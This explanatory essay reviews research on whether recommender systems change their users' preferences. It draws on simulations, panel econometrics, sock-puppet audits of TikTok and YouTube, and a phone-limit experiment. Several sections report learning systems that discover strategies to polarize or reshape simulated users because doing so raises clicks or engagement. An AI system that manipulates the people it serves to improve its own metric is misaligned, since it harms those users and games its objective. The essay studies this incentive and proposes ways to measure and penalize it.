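Curmei and colleagues simulated how each kind of user would interact with several recommenders. If the recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted rating, mere exposure makes the user's taste settle permanently on one item. If the recommender adds some randomness, her taste keeps shifting among the items. Conditioning makes her interest rise and collapse in cycles. When an item pleasantly surprises her, she likes it more and comes to expect more from it. Eventually a small disappointment turns her against it, and her interest falls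 to almost nothing before she takes to another item. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological literature and say that their equation may be at fault. They don't claim that any of the three equations would fit data from real recommenders well.

One of their recommenders is designed to change users' tastes by offering only items that lie in the direction in which a user's taste has just been moving. For users with fixed tastes, this is worse than the usual method of favoring highly rated items with some randomness, because it rules out good items unnecessarily. But for users subject to mere exposure, it achieves higher ratings and a more varied selection by keeping their tastes circling. A company that measured only engagement and diversity would conclude that this recommender was better for users, even though its advantage comes entirely from changing their tastes.

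### Preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, researchers at Facebook and Harvard model a feedback loop in which a slight preference grows into a strong one (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021). They assume that if the recommender predicts a user will probably like an item, her actual chance of liking it is somewhat higher than predicted, and if it predicts she probably won't, her actual chance is somewhat lower. In its plain-language account of the research, Facebook describes this as the main assumption.

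In a model by Kalimeris and colleagues, when the recommender predicts that a moderately sensitive user has a 62 percent chance of liking an item, the actual chance is 79 percent. The recommender learns from the user's clicks and raises its prediction. Once the prediction reaches 79 percent, the actual chance is 85 percent. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has no stable resting point. In their simulations, which used both artificial items and real ratings of films and songs, the chance of liking an item moved toward one if the user initially leaned toward it and toward zero otherwise. Even when only one item in a thousand was "problematic", the recommender showed more and more of these items to users with some initial affinity for them. Borderline items that resembled the problematic ones led the recommender to them.

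The proof relies on the unusual assumption that a user's real taste depends on the recommender's current estimate of it and is always a little more extreme. Curmei and colleagues object that this may get the causal relationship wrong. The user never sees the estimate, and it can affect her only through the items she gets. They also criticize an older model for letting interest in an item grow without limit, which they consider implausible. In all three of their own equations, preferences stay within bounds.

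Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who had been shown many videos with borderline nudity, which on average made up over a quarter of what they saw in a week. They cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these users and changed nothing for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. Apparently the feed had been showing them so much of it that even engagement suffered. But the experiment doesn't show whether the feed had changed their tastes beforehand, since the recommender could also have overreacted to a weakness they always had.

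Amplification may also be weaker in practice than in the model. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated audits which blindly follow recommendations reach more and more extreme content, while studies of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other means.

### Optimizers that discover the strategy

The feedback loop in preference amplification can occur even if the recommender doesn't aim to change anyone. Russell makes the stronger claim that training will favor recommendations for their effect on the user. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran some of the early simulations of this idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They observe that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. An algorithm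 that considers only the next click should not learn to change users, because the benefit comes only later. They tested whether such algorithms learn to do so anyway.

One test is a simple game that a learning program plays against its own past choices. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating in that round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. A myopic program, which learns only from the immediate reward, should therefore defect, and with one kind of ordinary training it did.

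Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperating in one round raised a copy's reward in the next, so copies that happened to cooperate tended to score well, and the method duplicated them. With large populations, cooperation often took over, although each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. Q-learning, another standard method, sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, because its current choice tended to match its previous one and it credited the benefits of the old choice to the new.

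Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. Whenever the recommender puts an article on some topic at the top of the page, the reader's interest in that topic grows. Readers who like the top article also become more likely to return. The researchers emphasize that the simulation assumes that the recommender changes its readers, so the experiment tests only whether population-based training makes the changes larger. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. It produced more change than ordinary training only among programs that were more than 60 percent accurate, and it produced less change among weaker ones.

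After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained on the site, so much of the apparent change in what readers wanted came from some readers leaving. The average user of a real platform could likewise become more extreme without any individual changing.

Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that no program benefits from changes it has caused. This remedy worked in the game but not on the news site.

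Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that these experiments did not use reinforcement learning, which platforms were beginning to adopt. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommendation can affect a user's opinions and that those opinions affect her later clicks, so a system rewarded for later clicks can gain by changing her opinions, which they call user tampering.

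Designers cannot easily prevent this, because the data don't record users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of both, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics.

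In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of political content, Q-learning consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations and then got more clicks by recommending content that matched the users' new views. The simulation was much smaller than a real platform, and they designed it to reproduce a known cause of opinion change. The result is evidence that a standard algorithm can find this strategy when it is available and increases clicks. But they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their result doesn't distinguish a user who wants something new from one who has been persuaded of a new fact.

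### Measuring the shift and penalizing it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues went on to ask how a company could predict such changes in users' preferences before releasing a recommender, and how it could discourage them.

Each of their simulated users has a hidden internal state, made up of her preferences and her beliefs about what the feed will offer next. The recommender observes only the menus it has offered and the items she has chosen. Preferences and items are represented as directions on a circle. An item pointing the same way as the user's preferences is worth 1 to her, one at a right angle is worth 0, and one in the opposite direction is worth −1. She usually picks something close to her preferences, but her choices are partly random.

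After each menu, she expects future menus to contain more of whatever was most common in this one. Her preferences then tend to move toward ones that the items she expects would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences, and choose convenient ones. Curmei and colleagues criticize an earlier version of the work for not discussing whether the theory applies to people using recommenders.

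Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that the recommender could get more engagement by changing users' preferences. All users start with preferences near 130 degrees on the circle. They choose less randomly if their preferences are near 80 degrees, and much less randomly near 270 degrees. Under the simulation's formula, a user at 270 degrees who chose from an evenly mixed menu would get an average value of about 0.86 from each item, while a user at 80 degrees would get about 0.45. The recommender therefore gets much more engagement from users once it has moved their preferences to 270 degrees.

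A real company would not know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer this. The network takes a user's past menus and choices and estimates her next preferences. The researchers supply a formula for how people choose, which converts this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next menu. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match users' actual choices.

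To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it offer a menu to a simulated user, and the network predicted her choice. They then added the menu and the choice to her history and repeated the process. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each, and estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules. It did somewhat worse at the harder task of estimating what preferences a user with a known history would have had if she'd had a different recommender from the start.

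The company would then have to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to cause much harm and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define bad changes. In one safe shift, the user keeps her initial preferences. In another, her preferences change as they would if the recommender offered items at random. The researchers call this a natural preference shift, and it roughly approximates how her preferences would change without a recommender.

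They measure how far a recommender has departed from a baseline by rescoring the items a user chose with the preferences she would have had under that baseline. The two scores will be far apart if she values her current choices but would have had no interest in them at the start. They also use these scores as a penalty in training. The penalized recommender maximizes an equally weighted sum of three scores, which rate the user's choices by her current, initial and natural preferences.

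They trained myopic recommenders, which maximize the score of the next choice, and long-horizon ones, which maximize the total score over many steps. The averages over 1,000 simulated users were as follows.

| Recommender | Choices scored by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
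| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one. It did this by moving users toward a single region of the circle, so far from where they started that their choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences.

The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though much less. It had no incentive to change them, but its menus still affected what users expected and so what they came to want. Making a recommender myopic removes an incentive to shift users' preferences, but they may shift anyway.

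The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement score by 2.21 points, to 5.28, and raised its score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. The higher score by initial preferences means that users' choices suited their initial preferences better than their later ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system that tries to keep preferences static is undesirable, and that their penalty will count against some harmless changes. For example, it could have discouraged the recommender from introducing the late-night viewer to chess.

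These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky and expensive with real people. Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon recommenders on the neural network's imitation of the users and tested them on the simulated users themselves. The three scores added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the penalty still worked when the recommender had learned from an imperfect model.

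The simulation tests only part of Russell's claim. Carroll and colleagues assumed that exposure changes preferences and that some preferences make people more predictable, and they found that a recommender trained over a long horizon exploits both effects. Freitas-Groff doubted that the gain from making people predictable would be large enough for an algorithm to detect. In this simulation the gain is large because the researchers made users much more consistent at 270 degrees. They say that they chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings are like this. The simulation does not test whether deployed recommenders meet these conditions.

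They also admit that their "preferences" are only "a latent for instantaneous behavior", a hidden quantity that accounts for what a person picks at a given moment. It does not capture longer-term preferences. If the late-night viewer picks more restoration clips at eleven, the network will infer the same change in preferences whether her impulse has grown or she has come to value the clips more. The penalty would treat the two changes alike, and it would also discourage a recommender from weakening an impulse the user was trying to overcome.

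More data of the same kind would not solve this, because different preferences can lead to the same choices, and the network's inferences depend on its formula for how people choose. If that formula assumes that people tend to pick what they value, the network will treat choices made out of temptation as evidence of what people value. To tell temptation from value, a researcher would need a formula that allows for temptation, and probably other evidence, such as the ratings that Anwar and colleagues use.

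### Users who resist and users with habits

The simulated users in these studies never object to having their preferences changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models a user who clicks less when she notices that her opinions have drifted. Each user has an innate opinion between −1 and 1. Clicking a recommended item pulls her current opinion toward it, while ignoring the item lets her opinion move back toward the innate one. Her friends' opinions influence her whether or not she clicks.

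For example, a user in the model might have no friends and an innate opinion of 0, on a platform that always recommends items at 1. If her next opinion is 40 percent innate opinion, 40 percent current opinion and 20 percent recommended item, it will settle at about 0.33 if she always clicks. If she then stops clicking, her opinion moves halfway back to 0 at every step. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's reactive user becomes less likely to click each time her opinion is more than some tolerance away from her innate opinion. They prove that her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero if the recommended items and her friends' opinions are far enough from her innate opinion.

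A platform that changes its users could therefore lose them, which would weaken the incentive in the earlier simulations. But this happens only if users notice the change and dislike it. If the late-night viewer now believes that eighty minutes of clips is a good way to spend an evening, she has no reason to click less. The model also depends on the assumption that people have an innate opinion to return to.

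Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, give the user separate systems for habit and planning, which Carroll and colleagues' single preference cannot represent. The habitual system values an action by the rewards that have followed it in the past. The goal-directed system works out where the action is likely to lead. The user acts on a weighted average of the two:

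Value of an action = β × goal-directed value + (1 − β) × habitual value

A user with a low β acts mostly out of habit. She can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media. A short session is rewarding and does little harm, but it may turn into a long one, and long sessions have unpleasant aftereffects.

Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender maximized engagement, users who found most content highly addictive usually ended up in a pattern the researchers class as addicted, choosing short-term rewards too often for their own long-term good. Those who found most content non-addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either type settled into moderate use.

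The researchers then added a second component to the recommender, which earned a reward when the user stayed away and a penalty when a session ran long. This made moderate use more common, but over time many users left altogether. Slowing the component that sought engagement helped because it gave the new one time to adapt. Updating both components after every interaction worked best, making moderate use more stable and substantially reducing addiction.

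In this model the rewards follow fixed rules, but the user's learned estimate of each action's value changes. Her habitual system can keep assigning a high value to opening the app even after her goal-directed system assigns a higher value to doing something else. Her response rule can therefore change without her ever approving of the change. The model doesn't show how common this is among real users, because Livella and colleagues used only synthetic data and set in advance how addictive each type of user would find the content.

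## What usage logs and automated accounts can show

Simulated users change because researchers program them to. To find out whether real users change, researchers often start with usage logs, which record what each account watched, clicked and skipped. Suppose the late-night viewer's log shows two restoration clips a night in January and thirteen a night in June. She may have grown fonder of the genre, but at least seven explanations fit the log.

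The recommender may be exploiting an impulse she has always had. She may have built up a habit, or her taste may have changed. She may have new information, such as the name of a channel she now looks up. The recommender may predict her tastes better and find more clips that she is glad to have watched. This differs from exploiting an impulse only in that she approves of the extra viewing. She may have followed a dozen restoration channels in March, so their clips now fill her feed. Or she may be playing restoration clips to the end, hoping the feed will show her fewer political arguments.

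A researcher could try three tests on her. The first would bring back the January menu and keep it fixed, whatever she clicks. The second would have her open a new account with no follows, so that the recommender has to learn about her from scratch. The third would offer her a nightly time limit that she can accept or refuse.

| Explanation | The January menu returns | She opens a fresh account | A researcher offers her a limit |
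|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited impulse | Her viewing drops at once | Her viewing starts low and climbs as slowly as it did the first time | She often accepts |
| Habit | Her viewing stays up, then fades over weeks | Her viewing starts above its January level, and the new feed may rebuild the habit before it fades | She accepts if she regrets the habit |
| Changed taste | Her viewing stays up for as long as the taste lasts | She picks the genre whenever it appears, so the feed fills with it sooner than the first time | She usually declines |
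| New information | Her viewing stays up if she can search, and drops if she can't | She looks up the channels she knows | She usually declines |
| Recommender knows an unchanged user better | Her viewing drops at once | Her viewing starts low and climbs as slowly as it did the first time | She usually declines |
| Changed follow list | Her viewing drops at once if the follows go too | Her viewing starts low until she follows the channels again | She usually declines |
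| Strategic user | It depends on whether she thinks her clicks still count | She clicks on the genre heavily in the first days to train the feed | She would rather control the feed than limit her time |

The limit is the least reliable of these tests, because people may want to cap something they enjoy. But it is the only one that distinguishes a recommender that exploits a user's impulses from one that has become better at predicting what she likes.

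### Person, account or model

If her viewing stays up or quickly recovers, something has lasted, and it could be in her, her account or the recommender's model. She may have acquired a habit, a taste or some knowledge. Her account stores her follows, watch history and notification settings. The model, meaning the estimates the recommender computes from her history and other people's, can change overnight when the company retrains it, even if she and her account stay the same.

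If she lent her phone to a friend, the friend would see the June feed, because the account and the model would be the same. If she opened a fresh account, she would keep her habits and tastes but lose her old follows and history. Either swap would be more informative than her log, where every entry depends on the person, the account and the model together.

### Two viewers who never change

Economists had a similar problem before recommenders existed. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed in the future. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives two possible reasons. In true state dependence, the experience itself changes what happens later, so an otherwise identical person who hadn't had it would behave differently. In spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured, and past unemployment is a sign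 of those differences rather than a cause of later unemployment.

Suppose Ana watches a restoration clip on 80 percent of nights and Ben on 20 percent, and what they do one night has no effect on the next. Neither of them ever changes. A researcher who pools their records finds that they watched on half of all nights. But after a night with a clip, the chance of another the next night is

(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.68

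and after a night without one it is 0.32. After two nights in a row with a clip the chance is 76 percent, and after three it is 79 percent. This looks just like a habit that strengthens with use. In fact, a longer run of clips only makes it more likely that the record is Ana's.

The remedy is to follow the same people over time and let each have a separate starting level. In simplified form, Heckman's equation is

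Chance of watching tonight = φ(i) + δ × number of past nights with a clip

where φ(i) is viewer i's own level and δ is the effect of each past night. If Ana and Ben have separate levels, δ is zero. If the researcher makes them share one, δ comes out positive, because Ana has both more past nights with a clip and a higher chance of watching tonight. Heckman applied a more elaborate model to married women's employment. Past work did affect current work among women beyond their childbearing years, but methods that handled differences between women badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

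Allowing each person a separate level isn't enough if those levels change over time. Heckman pictures each person drawing balls from an urn, where a red ball means the event happens. If each red ball drawn adds more red balls to the urn, there is true state dependence. If someone instead swaps a few balls at random after every draw, recent draws still help predict the next one, and older draws help less, even though the color drawn has no effect on what the urn contains. A viewer whose interests drift for reasons unrelated to the feed would leave a similar record. The unmeasured differences between the women in Heckman's data also faded over time in roughly this way.

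Heckman counts as true state dependence any effect of past experience on "preferences, prices, or constraints", and a recommender changes the constraints. If Ana clicks on a clip tonight and the feed offers her more tomorrow, the click raises her viewing even if she hasn't changed. So a researcher could control perfectly for differences between people, find a real effect of past viewing, and might still not know whether it came from a change in the viewers or in their feeds.

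### From the supermarket to Netflix

Supermarkets avoid part of this problem because they don't rearrange the shelves for each customer. Shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time, and Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that this tendency remained after flexible controls for differences in taste. Tastes that drift on their own did not explain it either. The tendency could still arise because buying a brand changes a shopper's preferences and creates loyalty, because looking for alternatives is too much trouble, or because shoppers are still learning how good each brand is. They report that their data fit loyalty, but not search or learning. This is good evidence that ordinary consumption can change what people want without any recommender, which is a reason not to blame a recommender for every such change.

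These estimates depend on an assumption about what a person was already used to, because a log rarely starts when the person's habits did. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) examined this problem with simulations and shopping records. They found that a wrong assumption can bias the estimated state dependence by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even when the records are fairly long. A log that starts in January omits the years the late-night viewer had probably already spent watching online videos.

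Supermarket prices also change. A discount can lead a household to try an unfamiliar brand, and researchers can see whether the household keeps buying it after the discount ends. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for any title, so there are no such discounts to study. Recommendations can lead subscribers to try something, but Netflix aims them at people who are likely to watch anyway. If a platform shows restoration clips only to people who love them, researchers can't tell from its logs how the clips would have affected anyone else.

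Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, therefore rely on randomness in what Netflix shows. The system sometimes explores at random in order to learn. The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, account for what the system knew about each user and treat the remaining variation in recommendations as random. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who each day either pick a title or watch nothing. In their model,

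Appeal of a title = fit with the user's current preferences + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

A five-week experiment tested the model on eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix showed each group more of some kinds of titles and less of others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they watched.

People to whom Netflix recommends a title are also much more likely to watch it than average users who don't get the recommendation. The researchers attribute 51.3 percent of this gap to selection, meaning that these people were more inclined to watch the title anyway, and 41.9 percent to targeting, meaning that they respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. The remaining 6.8 percent comes from exposure, the effect a recommendation would have on an average user. The researchers estimate that random recommendations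 would reduce viewing by 16 percent.

These figures suggest that Netflix's recommender works mostly by finding people who are already receptive to a title, but earlier recommendations may have made them receptive. The model computes a user's current preferences from what she has watched, including anything she watched only because Netflix recommended it. If recommendations gave her a taste for crime documentaries two years ago, that taste counts as selection today. The model also assigns the same preferences to any two users with the same history, so it can't distinguish users who became alike through what they watched from users who were alike to begin with. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating the effect of past viewing from differences between people.

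To learn whether recommendations change people's preferences, a researcher needs to vary the recommendations at random and later give everyone the same menu. For example, a platform could show restoration clips throughout March to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar viewers, then have both halves choose from the same menu in June. If the June menus were personalized instead, they would reflect the clicks from March, and any difference in viewing might come from the menus rather than from changed preferences.

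### Interests that drift

Other researchers use logs to describe how interests change, without trying to explain why. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used 30 days of activity on Meta's platforms to build a test of how well AI assistants understand individual users. They examined 1,554 trajectories, each following one user's engagement with one category of content. They class 77 percent as reinforced (the user kept coming back to the category), 13 percent as diminishing, 8 percent as emerging and 1 percent as short bursts.

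About a fifth of these interests grew or faded within a month. However, each "user" is synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten real people with similar interests and resamples from the pool to create each user. An emerging interest may therefore come from someone who had liked the topic all along but was more active late in the month. This is the problem of Ana and Ben again, within a single record. Jiang and colleagues also had an AI model infer the interests from hashtags, and they kept a long-term interest only if many separate events supported it, which probably favors steady interests over brief ones.

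Even accurate records of individuals would not show why their interests changed. People take up gardening in spring, follow an election, move house or make new friends, and their interests might have changed as much with a different feed or none. What they watch also depends on what the feed offers. If the late-night viewer was offered four restoration clips a night in January and twenty-six in June, and watched half of them each time, she went from two a night to thirteen without becoming more likely to watch a clip she was offered.

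Researchers can calculate this rate from logs that include skips. In the data behind *PersonaMem-v3*, nearly 64 percent of events are skips. A steady rate would be some evidence that her taste hasn't changed, but a rising rate would be harder to interpret, because the recommender may have become better at choosing which restoration clips to show her.

### Users who train their feeds

Even an accurate response rate may reflect what people believe about the algorithm rather than what they like. Theorists have modeled users who skip a tempting item to get better recommendations later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. They had 750 participants listen to songs on a music player built for the study and told half to expect personalized recommendations at the end. In the first session, everyone listened as they normally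 would. For the second, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's preferences.

Participants who read that the recommender relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it relied mainly on listening time. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so the descriptions could affect behavior only through what participants believed. Promising participants recommendations also changed almost everything the researchers measured. Participants were therefore probably not trying mainly to please the experimenters, since they would have had that motive with or without the promise.

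In a survey afterward, nearly half of respondents said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too much of it. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews similar findings that TikTok users have chosen whom to follow and what to like to shape their feeds.

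The experiment drew people's attention to the algorithm, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. It is still good evidence that usage logs can change while people's tastes stay the same. For example, a widely read article about how TikTok measures watch time could change many people's logs within a week without changing what they enjoy.

Strategic behavior could also distort the results of the reset. If the late-night viewer notices that her restoration clips have mostly disappeared, she may watch every one she can find to get them back. Her viewing of the genre would then stay high on the January menu, as it would if her taste had changed. The researcher could try to prevent this by telling her that her clicks won't affect what she sees later, but that would work only if she believed it.

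### Accounts whose desires cannot change

Researchers can also replace human users with automated accounts, often called sock puppets or bots. A program runs each account by a fixed rule, such as "watch every cooking video and skip everything else". The program can't form a habit or acquire a taste, so if its feed changes in a way that the feeds of comparison accounts do not, the algorithm is responsible.

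*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts to study TikTok's main feed. The study covered three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), with five runs for each. An account first searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. A language model labeled each video as on or off topic, and its labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96 percent of the time.

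Cooking videos made up 44.5 percent of the feed for the account that watched them and 8.5 percent for a comparison account that skipped everything. The shares were 44.5 and 1.5 percent for sports betting, and 38 and 1.5 percent for fitness. The cooking account watched 89 cooking videos, but a feed like the comparison account's would have contained only 17. In a person's log, this would look like a fast-growing interest in cooking, even though the account followed the same viewing rule throughout.

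Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to copy an account's history. They recorded what the app sent to TikTok about the videos an account had watched, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. In a test with cooking videos, the feeds of four copies had about as much cooking as the original's, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers could then make copies with the same history behave differently and compare what TikTok showed them.

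In one comparison, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for copies of an automated account that kept watching them, 16 percent for copies that skipped them and 4.75 percent for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed with no personalization. "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs.

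The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching the topic after avoiding it for 200 videos. They counted a "relapse" if such an account got significantly more videos on the topic than one that continued to avoid it. This happened in eleven of the fifteen runs after skipping and in five of fifteen after "Not Interested". These results don't show that the old interest had persisted in the account or the model, because an account that had never shown any interest in cooking would also get more cooking videos once it started watching them. To test for persistence, the researchers would have needed to compare the returning accounts with a new account that started watching the topic at the same time.

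Such results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of this kind and reported that their findings reproduce poorly and stay valid only briefly. For instance, earlier studies had found that watching more than 75 percent of a video made no significant further difference to the feed, but the new results contradicted this.

### Bots that start out as copies of real users

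Nobody uses TikTok by following a rule such as "watch every cooking video". An older study of YouTube, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), made its bots more realistic by starting them with real people's viewing histories. The histories came from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded in 2021 and 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content.

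For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked a sidebar video at random, and one picked a video at random from the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

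On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had gone on to watch. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, makes it more moderate.

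This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 were leading such users to more extreme videos than they would otherwise have watched. It is much weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. The researchers define preference as the gap between what a person watched and what a bot following recommendations watched. That gap includes the effects of habits, links from other sites and any taste that earlier recommendations had helped to create, since the panel's members could have been using YouTube for years before the records began. The researchers also note that YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so their findings don't apply to the years before that.

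A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adjusts when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar's recommendations looked like those for a centrist, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. The researchers also reused accounts after deleting their watch histories and found no sign of the earlier topics in the first recommendations. Most of what YouTube retained about a user seems to have depended on the stored history, which users can delete.

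These results help to interpret a slow return to old behavior. The late-night viewer watches 30 videos in an evening. If her interests had gone back to what they were in January, a sidebar that adjusted this fast would take only a night or so to stop offering the clips she no longer wanted. If her viewing took six weeks to decline, a delay in updating the sidebar could not be the whole reason, and habit would be a more likely explanation. The homepage's recommendations would be harder to rule out as a cause.

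Bots cannot show whether a feed changes its users' preferences, because they have no preferences to change. They also don't get bored, follow creators or tell friends about clips, and Kaplan and colleagues caution that real users may therefore get different results from the same controls.

But copied accounts could help with experiments on people. A researcher could give a newcomer a copy of the late-night viewer's account to test the June menu. If the newcomer lost interest after fifty minutes, the menu would account for only ten of the forty extra minutes, and the other thirty would probably come from a change in the late-night viewer.

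## Experiments that pay people to cut back or let them set limits

Automated accounts don't form habits or use an app for longer than they intended, so evidence about either has to come from people. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report the most useful experiment on the subject, which they ran with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

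Habit formation and self-control problems can each occur without the other. Someone who runs every morning may have a strong habit and no regrets. Someone who overeats at every wedding has trouble with self-control, but may find the food no harder to resist at the next wedding than at the last. Only habit formation necessarily changes how a person responds to the same situation.

The study recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. Each participant installed Phone Dashboard, a program that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

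A random quarter of participants were paid to use these six apps less for three weeks. They earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, which comes to $2.50 for every hour avoided. Separately, a random 60 percent got a feature that let them set a daily time limit for any app on their phone, but they weren't paid to set limits. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people who reached a limit either had to wait between two and twenty minutes for more time or couldn't get any.

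### When the payments stopped

The researchers announced the payment three weeks before it began and kept recording for six weeks after it ended.

| Three-week period | Daily use by people offered the payment, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Payment announced but not yet in effect | 5 minutes less |
| Payment in effect | 56 minutes less (39 percent) |
| First three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes less |
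| Next three weeks | 12 minutes less |

After the payments ended, about a third of the reduction remained over the next three weeks and about a fifth over the three weeks after that. Both groups then had the same apps at the same price, so the difference should have disappeared immediately if the payment had only made people resist fixed desires for a while. A habit stock predicts the gradual fading, so the payment seems to have temporarily changed people's preferences.

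Two measurements aren't enough to show whether the difference would eventually disappear. According to the researchers' own model, it would shrink by a little over a third every three weeks, from twelve minutes to about eight and then five. But a difference of a few minutes could also have been permanent.

The early announcement tested Becker and Murphy's prediction that people cut back on an addictive good before its price rises, since the payment in effect put a price on using the apps. Participants understood how habits work, since they predicted fairly accurately how much the payment would reduce their use, both while it lasted and afterward. But they hardly acted on this knowledge. Most of the five-minute reduction came soon after the announcement, when there was least reason for it. In the second half of the wait, they cut back by two minutes a day, compared with the sixteen the model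 predicts for fully forward-looking people. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know their habits will build up but don't take this into account when they use their phones.

### Limits that nobody had to set

The payment gave people a reason to use the apps less even if they didn't regret using them. Nobody was paid to set limits, yet 89 percent of the people who could set them chose, at some point, limits that would have restricted their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the study, 78 percent still had such limits. Over twelve weeks, being able to set limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

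Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks, which makes sense only if they expected to act on impulse despite their plans. People without the payment or the limits used the apps about six minutes a day more than they predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Participants seem to have known they had a self-control problem but slightly underestimated it.

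Part of the impulse may be toward the phone itself more than toward any particular feed. Limits reduced time on the six apps, but roughly half of that time went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. Paying people to cut back produced no detectable shift to other apps, and Allcott and colleagues do not explain the difference.

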